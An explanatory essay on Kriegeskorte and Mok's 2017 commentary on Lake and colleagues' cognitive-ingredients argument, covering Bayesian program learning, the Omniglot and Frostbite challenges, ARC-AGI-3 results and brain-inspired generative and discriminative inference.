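# Kriegeskorte and Mok's "Building machines that adapt and compute like brains" (2017)

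## The 2017 exchange and where the commentary stands in it

*Building machines that adapt and compute like brains* (2017), by the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Robert Mok, is a one-page commentary on how to build machines with human-like intelligence. It is a reply to *Building machines that learn and think like people*, a much longer article by four cognitive scientists. In that article, Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that the neural networks behind recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) lacked abilities that small children have. They thought engineers should look to cognitive science, the study of how the mind works, to find out what was missing. Kriegeskorte and Mok agreed, but thought engineers would need the study of the brain as well.

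Both texts appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes a long paper, the target article, alongside short replies from researchers in many fields. The journal calls these replies "Open Peer Commentary", and the target article's writers answer them in a single response. This exchange runs to 72 pages and includes 27 commentaries, from psychologists, philosophers, roboticists, neuroscientists and people at AI companies. A commentary gets a page or two, which is enough for an argument but seldom for new data, and Kriegeskorte and Mok report no experiment.

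### Neural networks and two kinds of inference

A neural network is a program made of many simple units that loosely imitate nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, weighting some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. The units are arranged in layers. Data such as the pixels of a photograph enter the first layer, and an answer such as "dog" comes out of the last. A deep neural network has further layers between them.

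A training algorithm sets the strengths of the connections. It compares the network's answers with the correct ones and shifts each strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over thousands or millions of examples. In 2012 a network of this type nearly halved the best previous error rate on the hardest test of object recognition then in use. It was a convolutional network, which applied the same small filters at every position in the image.

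A program can get from an image to a label by two routes. Discriminative inference is the direct one. The program learns P(y | X), the probability of a label y given the data X, and goes straight from one to the other, which is fast. Generative inference starts from a model of how the data arise. Such a model contains P(X | y), the probability of getting this image if the label is y, and P(y), how common the label is to begin with. Bayes' rule then gives the answer:

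P(y | X) = P(X | y) × P(y) / P(X)

Suppose a scrawl must be either a 1 or a 7, both digits are equally common, and 2% of 1s and 6% of 7s look like this scrawl. The chance that it is a 7 is then 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%. This method is slow when there are many possible causes to try, but it is flexible because the same model can also produce new 7s, which a purely discriminative program cannot directly do.

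### What Lake and colleagues proposed

The target article's central distinction is between pattern recognition and model building. Pattern recognition means finding features that predict a label or a reward. Model building means working out what causes what, which makes it possible to explain an event, imagine how it might have gone otherwise, and plan. Lake and colleagues argued that human thought is fundamentally model building, and that the successful neural networks of the time mostly did pattern recognition. They expected future networks to acquire the missing abilities, and they saw pattern recognition as a way to speed up reasoning that would otherwise take too long.

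They named five such abilities, the cognitive ingredients. Two of them appear in infancy. Intuitive physics is a grasp of how objects behave. At two months, and possibly earlier, infants expect objects to persist when out of sight and not to pass through one another. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. With it, someone who watches a skilled player steer around the birds in a video game can infer that birds are dangerous without first losing a life to one.

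The remaining ingredients concern learning. A causal model represents how the data was produced. For a written letter, it describes the movements of the pen. Compositionality means building new ideas from familiar parts. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle recognizes the wheels, platform, post and handlebars, and so already has most of the concept. Learning-to-learn means that earlier tasks make related later ones quicker to learn. Lake and colleagues left open whether the ingredients come from evolution or experience. For their purpose, it was enough that people have them before they start learning a new alphabet or game.

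### Letters and ice floes

Much of the argument relied on two test problems. One is the Characters Challenge, in which a machine has to learn unfamiliar handwritten characters from very few examples, as people do. By 2017, the best networks misclassified only 0.2% of test images of the ten ordinary digits, close to the human rate, but they had trained on 6,000 images per digit.

Convolutional networks did much worse than people when they had only one example of each character. Lake and two co-authors had compared people and programs on this task in 2015, using characters from the world's alphabets. After preliminary training on five alphabets, the networks had an error rate of 23%, against 4% for people. With six times as much preliminary training, their error rate was still two to three times the human rate. The team's own program, Bayesian program learning, infers the pen strokes behind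 a character, and it did as well as people after training on only five alphabets. From a single example, people could also draw new versions of the character, divide it into strokes, and invent new characters in the same style.

The Frostbite Challenge is named after a 1983 Atari game. The player hops between moving ice floes to collect pieces of an igloo while avoiding birds and bears, and must get inside the finished igloo before time runs out. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind had trained a program called the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, to play 49 Atari games from only the pixels and the score. It reached human level or better on 29 of them. Frostbite, which requires planning several steps ahead, was among its failures. After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% of what a professional player achieved with about two hours of practice. Later versions did much better, and one reached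 172% of the professional's score, though it had reached only 8% after 100 hours and 44% after 200.

Two of the authors, Ullman and Tenenbaum, then tried the game themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes of practice they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in single sessions, against the professional's average of 4,335. This is weak evidence about people in general, since there were two players and both had a stake in the result. Still, the difference between 20 minutes and hundreds of hours is so large that a stricter trial probably wouldn't remove it.

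Lake and colleagues were at least as interested in flexibility as in speed. They listed eleven other goals that a person could adopt on the spot, such as getting the lowest possible score, or beating a friend by just a little to avoid embarrassing them. They said the DQN would need retraining for a new goal, or even for a change in the colour of the objects. They described no experiment on this point, but one commentator, Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious, reported that merely changing the brightness of Breakout, another Atari game, badly damaged the DQN's play.

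One can object that the comparison is unfair because a human player has a lifetime of experience before starting the game and the network has none. Lake and colleagues agreed that this was so but did not consider it an objection. They replied that people never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like a person needs comparable knowledge, whatever its source. This is a good answer for building machines. But it means that the hours of play reflect a difference in starting points as well as any difference in how people and networks learn, and the two cannot be separated using the Frostbite figures alone.

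### What Kriegeskorte and Mok replied

Kriegeskorte and Mok both worked at the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge when they wrote the commentary. Kriegeskorte had already co-written one of the studies that compared deep networks with the ventral stream, the chain of visual brain areas that supports object recognition. That study, from 2014, found that the networks and the ventral stream represent images in similar ways.

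Kriegeskorte and Mok agree with much of the target article. They accept that people understand a scene far more deeply than the networks of the day did, and that psychologists should go on devising tasks at which people still beat the best programs. They call the approach of cognitive science "one required ingredient", but they disagree with Lake and colleagues in holding that brain science has to provide another. They argue that machines learned to recognise objects when engineers borrowed ideas from the brain, and that the same may well prove true of higher forms of thought. So they want researchers to build both cognitive-level models, which perform a mental task and are theories about knowledge and inference, and neural-level models, which perform their task with simplified, neuron-like units. Researchers should then work out how the two kinds relate, and test both against behaviour and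 brain activity. Kriegeskorte and Mok make no claim about risks from AI, whereas Lake and colleagues close their response with a few paragraphs on ethics, in which they judge that the risks are not existential for the foreseeable future.

### Three old disputes and a fourth

In their response, Lake and colleagues grouped the main disagreements into three decades-old disputes in cognitive science and noted that critics had attacked them from both sides of each.

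One disagreement was over nature and nurture. Matthew Botvinick and 18 co-authors, all at DeepMind, wanted machines to learn their own models of the world with as little hand-design as possible. They pointed out that designers can borrow from mature sciences of physics and psychology, but that no comparable science exists for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They also noted that a program with pen strokes built into it owes part of its success to its builders' long experience. Elizabeth Spelke and Joseph Blass took the side of nature and recommended models that begin with what human infants begin with. They noted that some animals can keep track of a hidden object the first time they encounter one, which suggests that such knowledge does not all come from experience. Lake and colleagues said they were neutral but leaned towards Spelke and Blass. They doubted that a fairly generic network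 could gain a real grasp of physics or of other minds through small adjustments alone.

Another dispute is over whether knowledge forms coherent theories or only fragments. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argued for fragments. They said that people feel they understand how a fridge stays cold, but when pressed can offer only a few sketchy and inconsistent remarks. They compared the mind to case law, in which judges settle each new case by its likeness to earlier ones without ever forming an overall theory. Lake and colleagues replied that even a shallow idea of a fridge is probably a small causal model with gaps in it. They named Daniel Dennett and Enoch Lambert as the critics on the other side. Dennett and Lambert had pointed out that birds and apes also have working expectations about objects and other animals, but that only humans turn these into something like a theory. The pairing is loose,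 because Dennett and Lambert were asking what separates people from animals and did not defend the view that everyday knowledge is coherent.

The last of the three concerns the form knowledge takes. A symbol is a separate token, such as one for "fish", that a program can combine with others by rule. In a distributed representation, the same content is a pattern of activity across many units, and no single unit stands for a fish. Steven Hansen and colleagues credited the recent gains in computer vision and translation to networks without explicit symbols. For instance, a network trained on several pairs of languages could translate between two languages that were not paired in its training. Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner wanted more symbols, because people reason by analogy, and analogy depends on relations between things. They wrote that simulations of human performance on such tasks need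 10 to 100 relations per example, and that distributed representations had trouble with one or two. Lake and colleagues thought their ingredients could work in either form, and suggested the idea of a physical object as a minimal symbol that both sides might accept.

Kriegeskorte and Mok take no side in any of this. They disagree with Lake and colleagues about when knowledge of the brain should guide the work. The vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to analyze an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical form in which the algorithm runs. He held that a full account has to cover all three. In a pocket calculator, the computation is addition, the algorithm might be to add digits from the right and carry, and the physical form is a circuit. Two calculators can compute the same sums with different algorithms, so knowing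 what a system computes is not enough to know how it does so. In Marr's terms, Lake and colleagues wanted to begin with the computation and work down to the brain later. Kriegeskorte and Mok, like George and two other groups of commentators, wanted what is known about the brain to guide the work already.

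## Building the model: start from the mind, the brain or both

To build a human-like machine, engineers first have to know what existing machines lack. Kriegeskorte and Mok want engineers to use the tasks psychologists devise as benchmarks for measuring progress and comparing rival approaches.

### A benchmark that people no longer clearly win

A good recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and may be able to click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. This overlaps heavily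 with the intuitive physics and intuitive psychology on Lake and colleagues' list. The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time they play a game, so a program gains little by trying everything.

At launch, people could solve all of the games and the best AI systems scored below 1%. The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports two scores from the foundation's tests of that model. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the other setup, which uses an adapter for each company's models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compress long conversations.

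Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level only from those who finished it.

By November the best models scored at or near the maximum. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't give the setup behind each score. That month the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported much lower scores for the standard setup. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* he quoted ARC Prize's 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* he gave 79% for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% had come with an adapted setup. Whether people still beat the best models at ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on how much help with memory the models are allowed.

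High scores on such tests can also mislead. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving puzzles from an earlier version of the benchmark, used that benchmark's own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of similar material in training. If a company generates millions of look-alike puzzles and trains its model on them, the model hardly needs to adapt to anything new. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent this by making the games differ from one another. They suspected two games of being too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

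People still use far less energy than machines. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. The comparison is very rough, because the first figure covers only the electricity for one game and the second is the price of a run through a whole set of games, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

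A benchmark can expose a weakness but gives engineers little idea of how to fix it, so Kriegeskorte and Mok look to the brain for solutions.

### The argument from object recognition

Kriegeskorte and Mok start their argument from one success, core object recognition, which means naming the main object in an image at a glance, despite changes in its position, size and viewing angle. They write that brain-inspired machines have "conquered" pattern recognition. They are more cautious about higher cognition, where they offer the same approach as a reasonable bet.

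As evidence they cite several comparisons of networks with brains, two of them from 2014. In *Deep supervised, but not unsupervised, models may explain IT cortical representation*, Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 models with inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral stream. They used brain scans of people and single-cell recordings from monkeys that viewed the same pictures. The closest model was a deep network trained on more than a million labelled photographs, but it matched IT fully only after the researchers reweighted its features and added new ones that separated animate from inanimate things, and faces from everything else.

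In the other study, *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Daniel Yamins and colleagues recorded from IT in monkeys. They selected a network for how well it recognised objects, without using the recordings. Its top layer still predicted about half of the explainable variation in responses at individual recording sites.

Both studies are good evidence that successful networks resemble the ventral stream, but weaker evidence that knowledge of the brain produced the success. The study by Yamins and colleagues could even be used against Kriegeskorte and Mok, because it suggests that engineers who aim only for good performance will get brain-like representations as a by-product. Kriegeskorte and Mok could reply that Yamins's team searched only among layered networks of a kind that neuroscience had inspired, so knowledge of the brain had already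 narrowed the search. That seems right for the layered design and the small repeated filters, which owe a lot to studies of the visual system, but not for the million labelled photographs, the training algorithm or the fast graphics chips.

The step from object recognition to higher cognition is harder to defend, because one success in the best-understood part of the brain is weak evidence for success elsewhere. Object recognition was a favourable case because it takes people a fraction of a second and relies on a chain of brain areas that researchers had studied for decades. In 2017 neuroscientists had no comparable map of how a person plans a journey or works out what someone else believes.

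Kriegeskorte and Mok have another reason for studying the brain, which would hold even if brain-inspired engineering never succeeded again. They want to understand human intelligence as well as invent machines, and an account of how humans think has to be consistent with how the brain works.

### Software before hardware

Lake and colleagues had expected this sort of challenge. In the target article, they write that the clearest path to a computational account of intelligence is to understand the "software" before the "hardware". They credit neuroscience with neural networks and simple forms of learning from reward, and use both in their own proposals for fast thinking. They also accept that a clash with a known brain mechanism would count against a cognitive theory, but complain that researchers know very few such mechanisms for certain.

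Lake and colleagues' main example is backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error by passing the error back from the last layer to the first. In 1989 Francis Crick pointed out that this seems to require signals to travel backwards along the axon, the fibre that carries a nerve cell's output, which real nerve cells do not seem to do. Researchers used the algorithm anyway, eventually to train the best pattern recognition systems in existence. By 2017 some had proposed versions that avoid Crick's problem. Lake and colleagues note that nobody had found backpropagation in the brain or ruled it out.

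Many researchers, by contrast, regard Hebbian learning as biologically sound because laboratory experiments have produced effects like it. In Hebbian learning, a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active at nearly the same time. Lake and colleagues doubt that this explains much learning. The best-known laboratory effect, long-term potentiation, requires the two signals to arrive much closer together than the events that people and animals learn to connect. It also fades over days, while learned behaviour can last for weeks or months. And it does not return any faster the second time, although an animal quickly relearns a habit it has lost. Lake and colleagues therefore reverse the usual argument and suggest that researchers should be suspicious of a proposed brain mechanism if it cannot account for what people do.

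These examples do show that it would have been a mistake to reject a method because it seemed unlike the brain, but Kriegeskorte and Mok never propose to reject anything on those grounds. They treat the brain as a source of ideas, and one can borrow from it without banning ideas from elsewhere.

In their response to the commentaries, Lake and colleagues address Kriegeskorte and Mok by name and more directly. They agree that progress on basic object recognition had been remarkable but deny that anyone had conquered it. When one object passes behind another, people see it as continuing behind the obstacle. Most networks of the time had no explicit representation of depth and had to treat the hidden part as a kind of noise. Networks also had trouble with several objects at once, with the detailed shape and surface of objects they had no label for, and with learning a new type of object from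 a few examples.

Lake and colleagues were right that "conquered" was too strong, but their list does not clearly count against studying the brain. The brain copes with hidden objects very well, so a researcher could just as easily take the list as a reason to study it more closely. The list does support their view about the order of work. Researchers learned from behavioural experiments that people perceive partly hidden objects as whole, so neuroscientists knew what they had to explain.

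### Other arguments for the brain

The commentators who sided with Kriegeskorte and Mok each had a different reason.

Dileep George pointed out that nerve cells in the visual cortex have sideways connections to their neighbours. He took these as a sign that the brain's internal model includes the assumption that contours continue smoothly. Lake and colleagues found this plausible but incomplete, because people expect surfaces to be continuous in three dimensions, even where this breaks the continuity of a contour in the flat image. Here too, they said, neuroscientists have to explain what the behavioural evidence shows. Even so, George's proposal is more useful to an engineer than a general appeal to the brain, because he identified a feature that someone could build and test.

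In *Understand the cogs to understand cognition*, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording warned that the abilities on Lake and colleagues' list of ingredients might not correspond directly to mechanisms in the developing brain. If they are right, an engineer who builds one module for intuitive physics and another for intuitive psychology may be copying psychologists' categories rather than the brain's mechanisms.

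Gianluca Baldassarre and three colleagues at Italy's National Research Council probably made the best case in the exchange for starting from the brain. Lake and colleagues had conceded in the target article that training a network with a fixed design may never produce the cognitive ingredients, however much data it gets, and that someone may have to search through many designs. Baldassarre and colleagues replied that there are far too many possible designs to search blindly. Evolution did so, but over millions of years. They compared the good designs to small islands in an ocean and proposed using the brain, which evolution has already found, as a compass.

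Kriegeskorte and Mok also describe what an engineer might copy from the brain. Engineers usually list the functions a machine needs and build a part for each. The brain seems instead to be organised partly by ways of learning. On their account, the cortex stores associations, the basal ganglia learn from reward which information to select, and the cerebellum handles fast timing, possibly by learning from errors. Other structures, which link the brain to the body, supply motivation. Each of these serves many functions. This argument is stronger than the one from object recognition because it doesn't rest on a single past success, but it assumes that good designs are rare and that engineers cannot find one by themselves.

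### Where the later progress came from

Another possibility was that engineers would need neither psychology nor neuroscience. In a note to the target article, Lake and colleagues quote a textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They also mention researchers who hoped that enough data, varied tasks and computing power would suffice. Lake and colleagues sympathise with this hope but are "not sure it is a realistic one".

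Eight years later Brenden Lake, the lead author of the target article, co-wrote a paper that makes the hope look much more realistic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern networks combine familiar parts, produce new structures and learn quickly to a degree comparable with people, if we hold both to the same standards. For example, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes.

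Griffiths and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger networks, more data, better training methods and new architectures, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They don't list neuroscience as a cause. In their account, the brain contributed the basic idea of neuron-like units joined by weighted links, which is as old as the field. Their subject is symbols and they weren't trying to trace the influence of neuroscience, so the omission is only weak evidence against the expectation that the brain would keep supplying the decisive ideas.

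It is hard to say which field deserves credit for the transformer, the most important AI design of the past decade. It relies on attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. In 2017 Lake and colleagues described early forms of attention as a parallel to human perception and a welcome case of psychology improving AI. Griffiths and colleagues compare the transformer's version to the way a computer looks up an item in memory. The transformer is a success for cognitive science under the first comparison and for ordinary computer engineering under the second, with little credit going to neuroscience under either.

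This does not completely refute Baldassarre and colleagues. The transformer was a new architecture, so progress did require searching through designs, as they and Lake's team had said, but engineers found it without relying on knowledge of how the basal ganglia are organized.

### Did the networks acquire the ingredients?

If large networks now have the cognitive ingredients, they acquired them in a way that neither side recommended in 2017. Nobody programmed language models with rules for combining concepts. Griffiths and colleagues point to two sources of help. One is meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks until it can learn a new one quickly. This is close to the learning-to-learn on the original list, and researchers sometimes train for it deliberately. The other is the training data. People used grammar and logic to write the text and computer code that networks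 learn from, so the data already contained some of the structure.

Language models also train on trillions of words, while Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates of 10 to 100 million for a person. Networks trained on only the human amount are much less impressive. Small changes in spelling or capitalisation can still change a model's behaviour in odd ways.

Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is the most striking sign of model building, the ability at the centre of the target article. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, in a shorthand it invented as it played. Its notes recorded where the objects were, how they interacted, and which moves had to come in which order. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of pure neural networks, called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds explicit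 symbolic models of a world. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was, or much about how the system worked. Without knowing how OpenAI built and trained Astra, outsiders can't say how far it acquired the ability by itself.

Models do less well on intuitive physics, at least smaller ones. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested an idea from cognitive science, that people come to understand the physical world by acting on it. They showed pictures of small block towers with one block out of place to a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. One version learned by trial and error, choosing how far to move the block and receiving a reward that depended on the result. The other learned from examples of correct moves. Another task was to judge whether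 a tower was stable.

Both versions became nearly perfect at most of the tasks they had trained on. For example, after 10,000 training steps on the stability task, the version that learned from examples judged 97% of new towers correctly and the other judged 94%. But neither version reliably transferred its skill. A model that had learned to centre a block on top of a tower scored about 20 out of 20 on that task. When it had to make the same sideways correction to a block on the floor, its score fell slightly below zero, whichever way it had trained.

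Part of the trouble was the form of the answer. One version had learned to give two numbers and kept doing so when the new task called for one. Its average score was 5.4, or 12.8 counting only answers in the correct form, which is still well short of the maximum.

So trial and error, an idea taken directly from the study of the mind, brought no clear benefit. But the test was limited, because the model made only one move per picture and got one reward, whereas a child can spend an afternoon playing with a box of bricks. The main experiments also used a model with 8 billion adjustable connections, which is small by current standards, so they do not establish what the largest models can do.

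The researchers then found that they could read a tower's stability quite accurately from the activity of the network's units, even though the model did not reliably use this information on new tasks. Someone who had studied only the model's answers would have concluded that the information was missing. Before trying to fix the model, an engineer would need to know that the problem was in how it used the information.

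## Relating the two kinds of model: data, computation and fast inference

Kriegeskorte and Mok's second task is to work out how a cognitive-level model and a neural-level model of the same ability relate to each other. Suppose one model uses pen strokes to explain how people recognise a letter, and another uses thousands of neuron-like units. If both are right, we should be able to show how the units carry out the reasoning about strokes.

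Kriegeskorte and Mok relate the two kinds of model through a trade-off between data and computation. A network that starts from scratch needs a lot of training. Bayesian program learning has more knowledge built in and can learn a character from one example, but they object that it needs "unrealistically large amounts of computation" and that models like it don't always scale up to complex real-world problems. People seem to need neither that much training nor that much computation, since they can learn a letter from one example and recognise it almost at once. Kriegeskorte and Mok give no figures for the computation, so their objection is hard to judge without looking at how the program works.

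### From ink to pen strokes

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, treat a character as a short program for drawing it. The smallest parts are sub-strokes, which are simple pen movements separated by brief pauses. The model has a library of 1,250 of these, learned from recordings of people drawing. A stroke consists of one or more sub-strokes made between putting the pen down and lifting it. A relation specifies whether each new stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of the others. A program for a capital T might draw a horizontal line, then start a second stroke halfway along it and go straight down.

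To invent a character, the model chooses the number of strokes, the sub-strokes in each and the relations between them, and favours whatever was common in the alphabets it trained on. To draw an example, it runs the program with small random changes in shape, size and position, because nobody writes a letter the same way twice. It then lays down ink along the path of the pen. The probability of the whole sequence is a product of three terms:

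P(program, drawing, image) = P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)

P(program) is higher for characters made of familiar movements. P(drawing | program) allows for normal variation in handwriting, and P(image | drawing) measures how well the ink matches the pixels.

To recognise a character, the model must infer the program from the image. It first thins the lines to a width of one pixel and marks the points where they end or fork. It then traces a random path over this skeleton until it has covered every line, usually going straight on at a fork instead of turning sharply. The model repeats this until it has 150 candidate drawings or 100 different strokes. It cuts the strokes into sub-strokes, scores the candidates and keeps the best few. Finally, it adjusts their shapes to fit the original image, tries other stroke orders and directions, and splits or joins strokes if that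 improves the score.

### How accurate it was

In the main test, people and programs saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would give an error rate of 95%. The table gives the error rates that Lake and colleagues reported in 2015. The programs had trained on either 30 other alphabets or five, and the five-alphabet results have two figures because the team tried two different sets of five. A dash means no reported result.

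| | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People (no special training) | 4.5% | – |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| The same, without learning-to-learn about variation between drawings | 11.0% | – |
| The same, without compositionality | 14.0% | – |
| Siamese network, trained to judge whether two images show the same character | 8.0% | – |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |

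The program did not clearly beat people, who answered quickly and were not paid for accuracy. Removing individual parts of the program showed that it needed more than a good search method. When it had to treat every character as one continuous stroke, its error rate more than quadrupled.

The comparison with the networks was less even. Bayesian program learning learned from recordings of pen movements as well as images, whereas the networks saw only images. Its designers had also built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes. The gap in performance therefore shows how useful that knowledge is, but not that a network given the same knowledge would do badly.

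Networks improved over the next three years, mostly through more training data. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed the results in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), named after their collection of characters. They retrained one of the best new methods, a prototypical network, which learns from many small one-example problems. Its error rate was 13.7% after training on 30 alphabets and about 30% after five. Rotating the training characters to create four times as many lowered the 30-alphabet error rate to 6.0%. Another network, which compared two images through repeated glances, had an error rate of 1.5% when trained on the rotated characters and randomly distorted copies.

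That is lower than the human error rate, but people don't need to study thousands of rotated letters first. Bayesian program learning had held the record on the same task without such extra images, according to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021). These results fit well with Kriegeskorte and Mok's description that networks could match people, but only with far more data.

### How much computation it needed

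The settings in the 2015 paper also give some idea of how much computation the model needs. To compare a new image with 20 examples, the model refits its five best programs for each example to the new image, which takes 100 refits. It then refits its five best programs for the new image to each of the 20 examples, bringing the total to 200. Each refit is a small optimisation problem. A trained network would need only one pass for each of the 21 images.

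The number of possible programs also grows very quickly with the number of strokes. Suppose the strokes have already been identified and the model has to infer only their order and direction. There are n! possible orders for n strokes and 2 directions for each stroke, which gives n! × 2ⁿ combinations. A plus sign has two strokes, so it has 2 × 4 = 8 possibilities.

| Strokes | Orders and directions |
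|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 384 |
| 5 | 3,840 |
| 6 | 46,080 |
| 10 | about 3.7 billion |

The full problem is much bigger, because the model also has to choose how to divide the ink into strokes, which sub-strokes to use and how the strokes connect. To handle the growing number of possibilities, Lake and colleagues' program tries every stroke order and direction only for characters of up to five strokes, and tries a random selection for more complicated ones.

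Hansen and colleagues, who defended neural networks in the 2017 exchange, thought this was a basic flaw. They argued that such a search works for handwritten characters because the designers can build in knowledge that suits the characters. In everyday situations, which are more open-ended, they said the search becomes impractical and the gradual adjustments of network training do far better. They also doubted that evolution could have supplied this knowledge, since people invented writing only recently.

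The table confirms that they were right about blind search, but recent work shows how much guidance can help a search. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, including Brenden Lake, studied people's wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1. In this older relative of ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers looked for a program that would produce exactly that answer. They gave a language model the wrong answer and a correct program for the puzzle, and asked it to suggest changes to a few lines. They then ran the altered programs and kept only those that reproduced the person's mistake.

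For comparison, the team tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all. This reproduced about 26% of the wrong answers. The language model reproduced about twice as many, partly because it could change several lines at once. With only 15 suggestions per answer, it found 89% of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found.

This weakens the claim that searching through programs is impractical outside narrow tasks, but it doesn't count against neural networks, because a neural network guided the search. The search was also much easier than a person's, since the language model started from a correct program and had the target answer. LeGris and colleagues say that their method does not describe how people arrive at a rule.

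### A quick guess and a correction

Kriegeskorte and Mok believe the brain gets around the trade-off by combining two kinds of processing. Bottom-up signals from the eye produce a quick discriminative guess. Top-down signals carry expectations from higher brain areas to lower ones, so the brain can check the guess against a generative model. On their account, the signals cycle repeatedly within areas and between distant ones, and the brain soon settles on an answer.

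An example adapted from Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues' *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024), with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Someone glimpses a bear across a field. It could be a real bear two metres tall and 20 metres away, or a teddy bear 30 centimetres tall and three metres away. Each bear's height is a tenth of its distance, so both take up the same amount of the visual field. The quick guess is "bear", with the two possibilities about equally likely.

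Each possibility leads to a different prediction about the rest of the scene. Suppose a fence post ten metres away crosses the bear's outline. The post should hide part of a real bear, whereas a teddy should hide part of the post. The edges there are blurred, but they are four times as likely to look this way if the post is in front of the bear as they are if it is behind. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a real bear shift from 1:1 to 4:1, so its probability rises from 50% to 80%. The new estimate can then help to interpret other unclear details, such as whether a faint line across the bear's side is fence wire or a seam. This process repeats until the estimates stop changing.

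Message passing is one way to interpret a scene without comparing every possible interpretation of the whole. Each part of the system estimates one small thing, such as which object an edge belongs to. It sends a summary of its estimate to the parts it is connected to, receives theirs and updates its estimate.

George argued for message passing in his own commentary, and was surprised that Lake and colleagues had named only Markov chain Monte Carlo as the main tool for inference. Markov chain Monte Carlo makes random changes to a hypothesis and tends to keep the ones that fit the data better. It reaches the right probabilities if it runs for long enough, but that can take a very long time. George thought message passing better matched the speed of many areas of the cortex. It isn't guaranteed to reach the right probabilities, but he said it often works well in practice, and it can still answer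 many different questions using the same model.

George's group also built a network with a more explicitly compositional design. In the 2019 review, it had an error rate of 7.3% on the character task after training on 30 alphabets without extra images. That was about half the error rate of the prototypical network under the same conditions, but roughly twice that of Bayesian program learning. Lake and colleagues thought the network's drawings of new examples of a character looked reasonable but varied too little. The result suggests that a network can need less data if its designers give it the right structure, though one test can't establish how the brain works.

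### How much the two sides really disagreed

Lake and colleagues had already proposed a way to speed up inference. In the target article, they concede that searching a whole space of programs is usually intractable, but point out that people seldom search blindly. Someone asked for the deepest point in the Pacific may not know the answer, but knows it must be a place on a map.

Lake and colleagues suggested training a neural network to go straight from a question to a small set of plausible answers, which they call "learning to do inference". This is known as amortisation, because the system does the heavy computation once, during training, and uses the result every time it recognises something. The generative model can supply the training data. It can produce a million random characters together with the programs that drew them, and the network can learn to recover the program from the image.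 Answers to different questions then become correlated, because the same network helps to produce them all. Lake and colleagues cite some evidence of such correlations in people.

Bayesian program learning had already combined bottom-up and top-down inference. Lake and colleagues report in the 2015 paper that they had found generic Monte Carlo methods slow and likely to get stuck, so they took inspiration from the speed of human perception. Their program makes quick bottom-up guesses through random walks over the skeleton, then checks them top-down through fitting. Kriegeskorte and Mok therefore draw too sharp a contrast between a slow cognitive model and a brain that combines both directions, although the program still needs hundreds of separate optimisations to combine them and has no neuron-like units.

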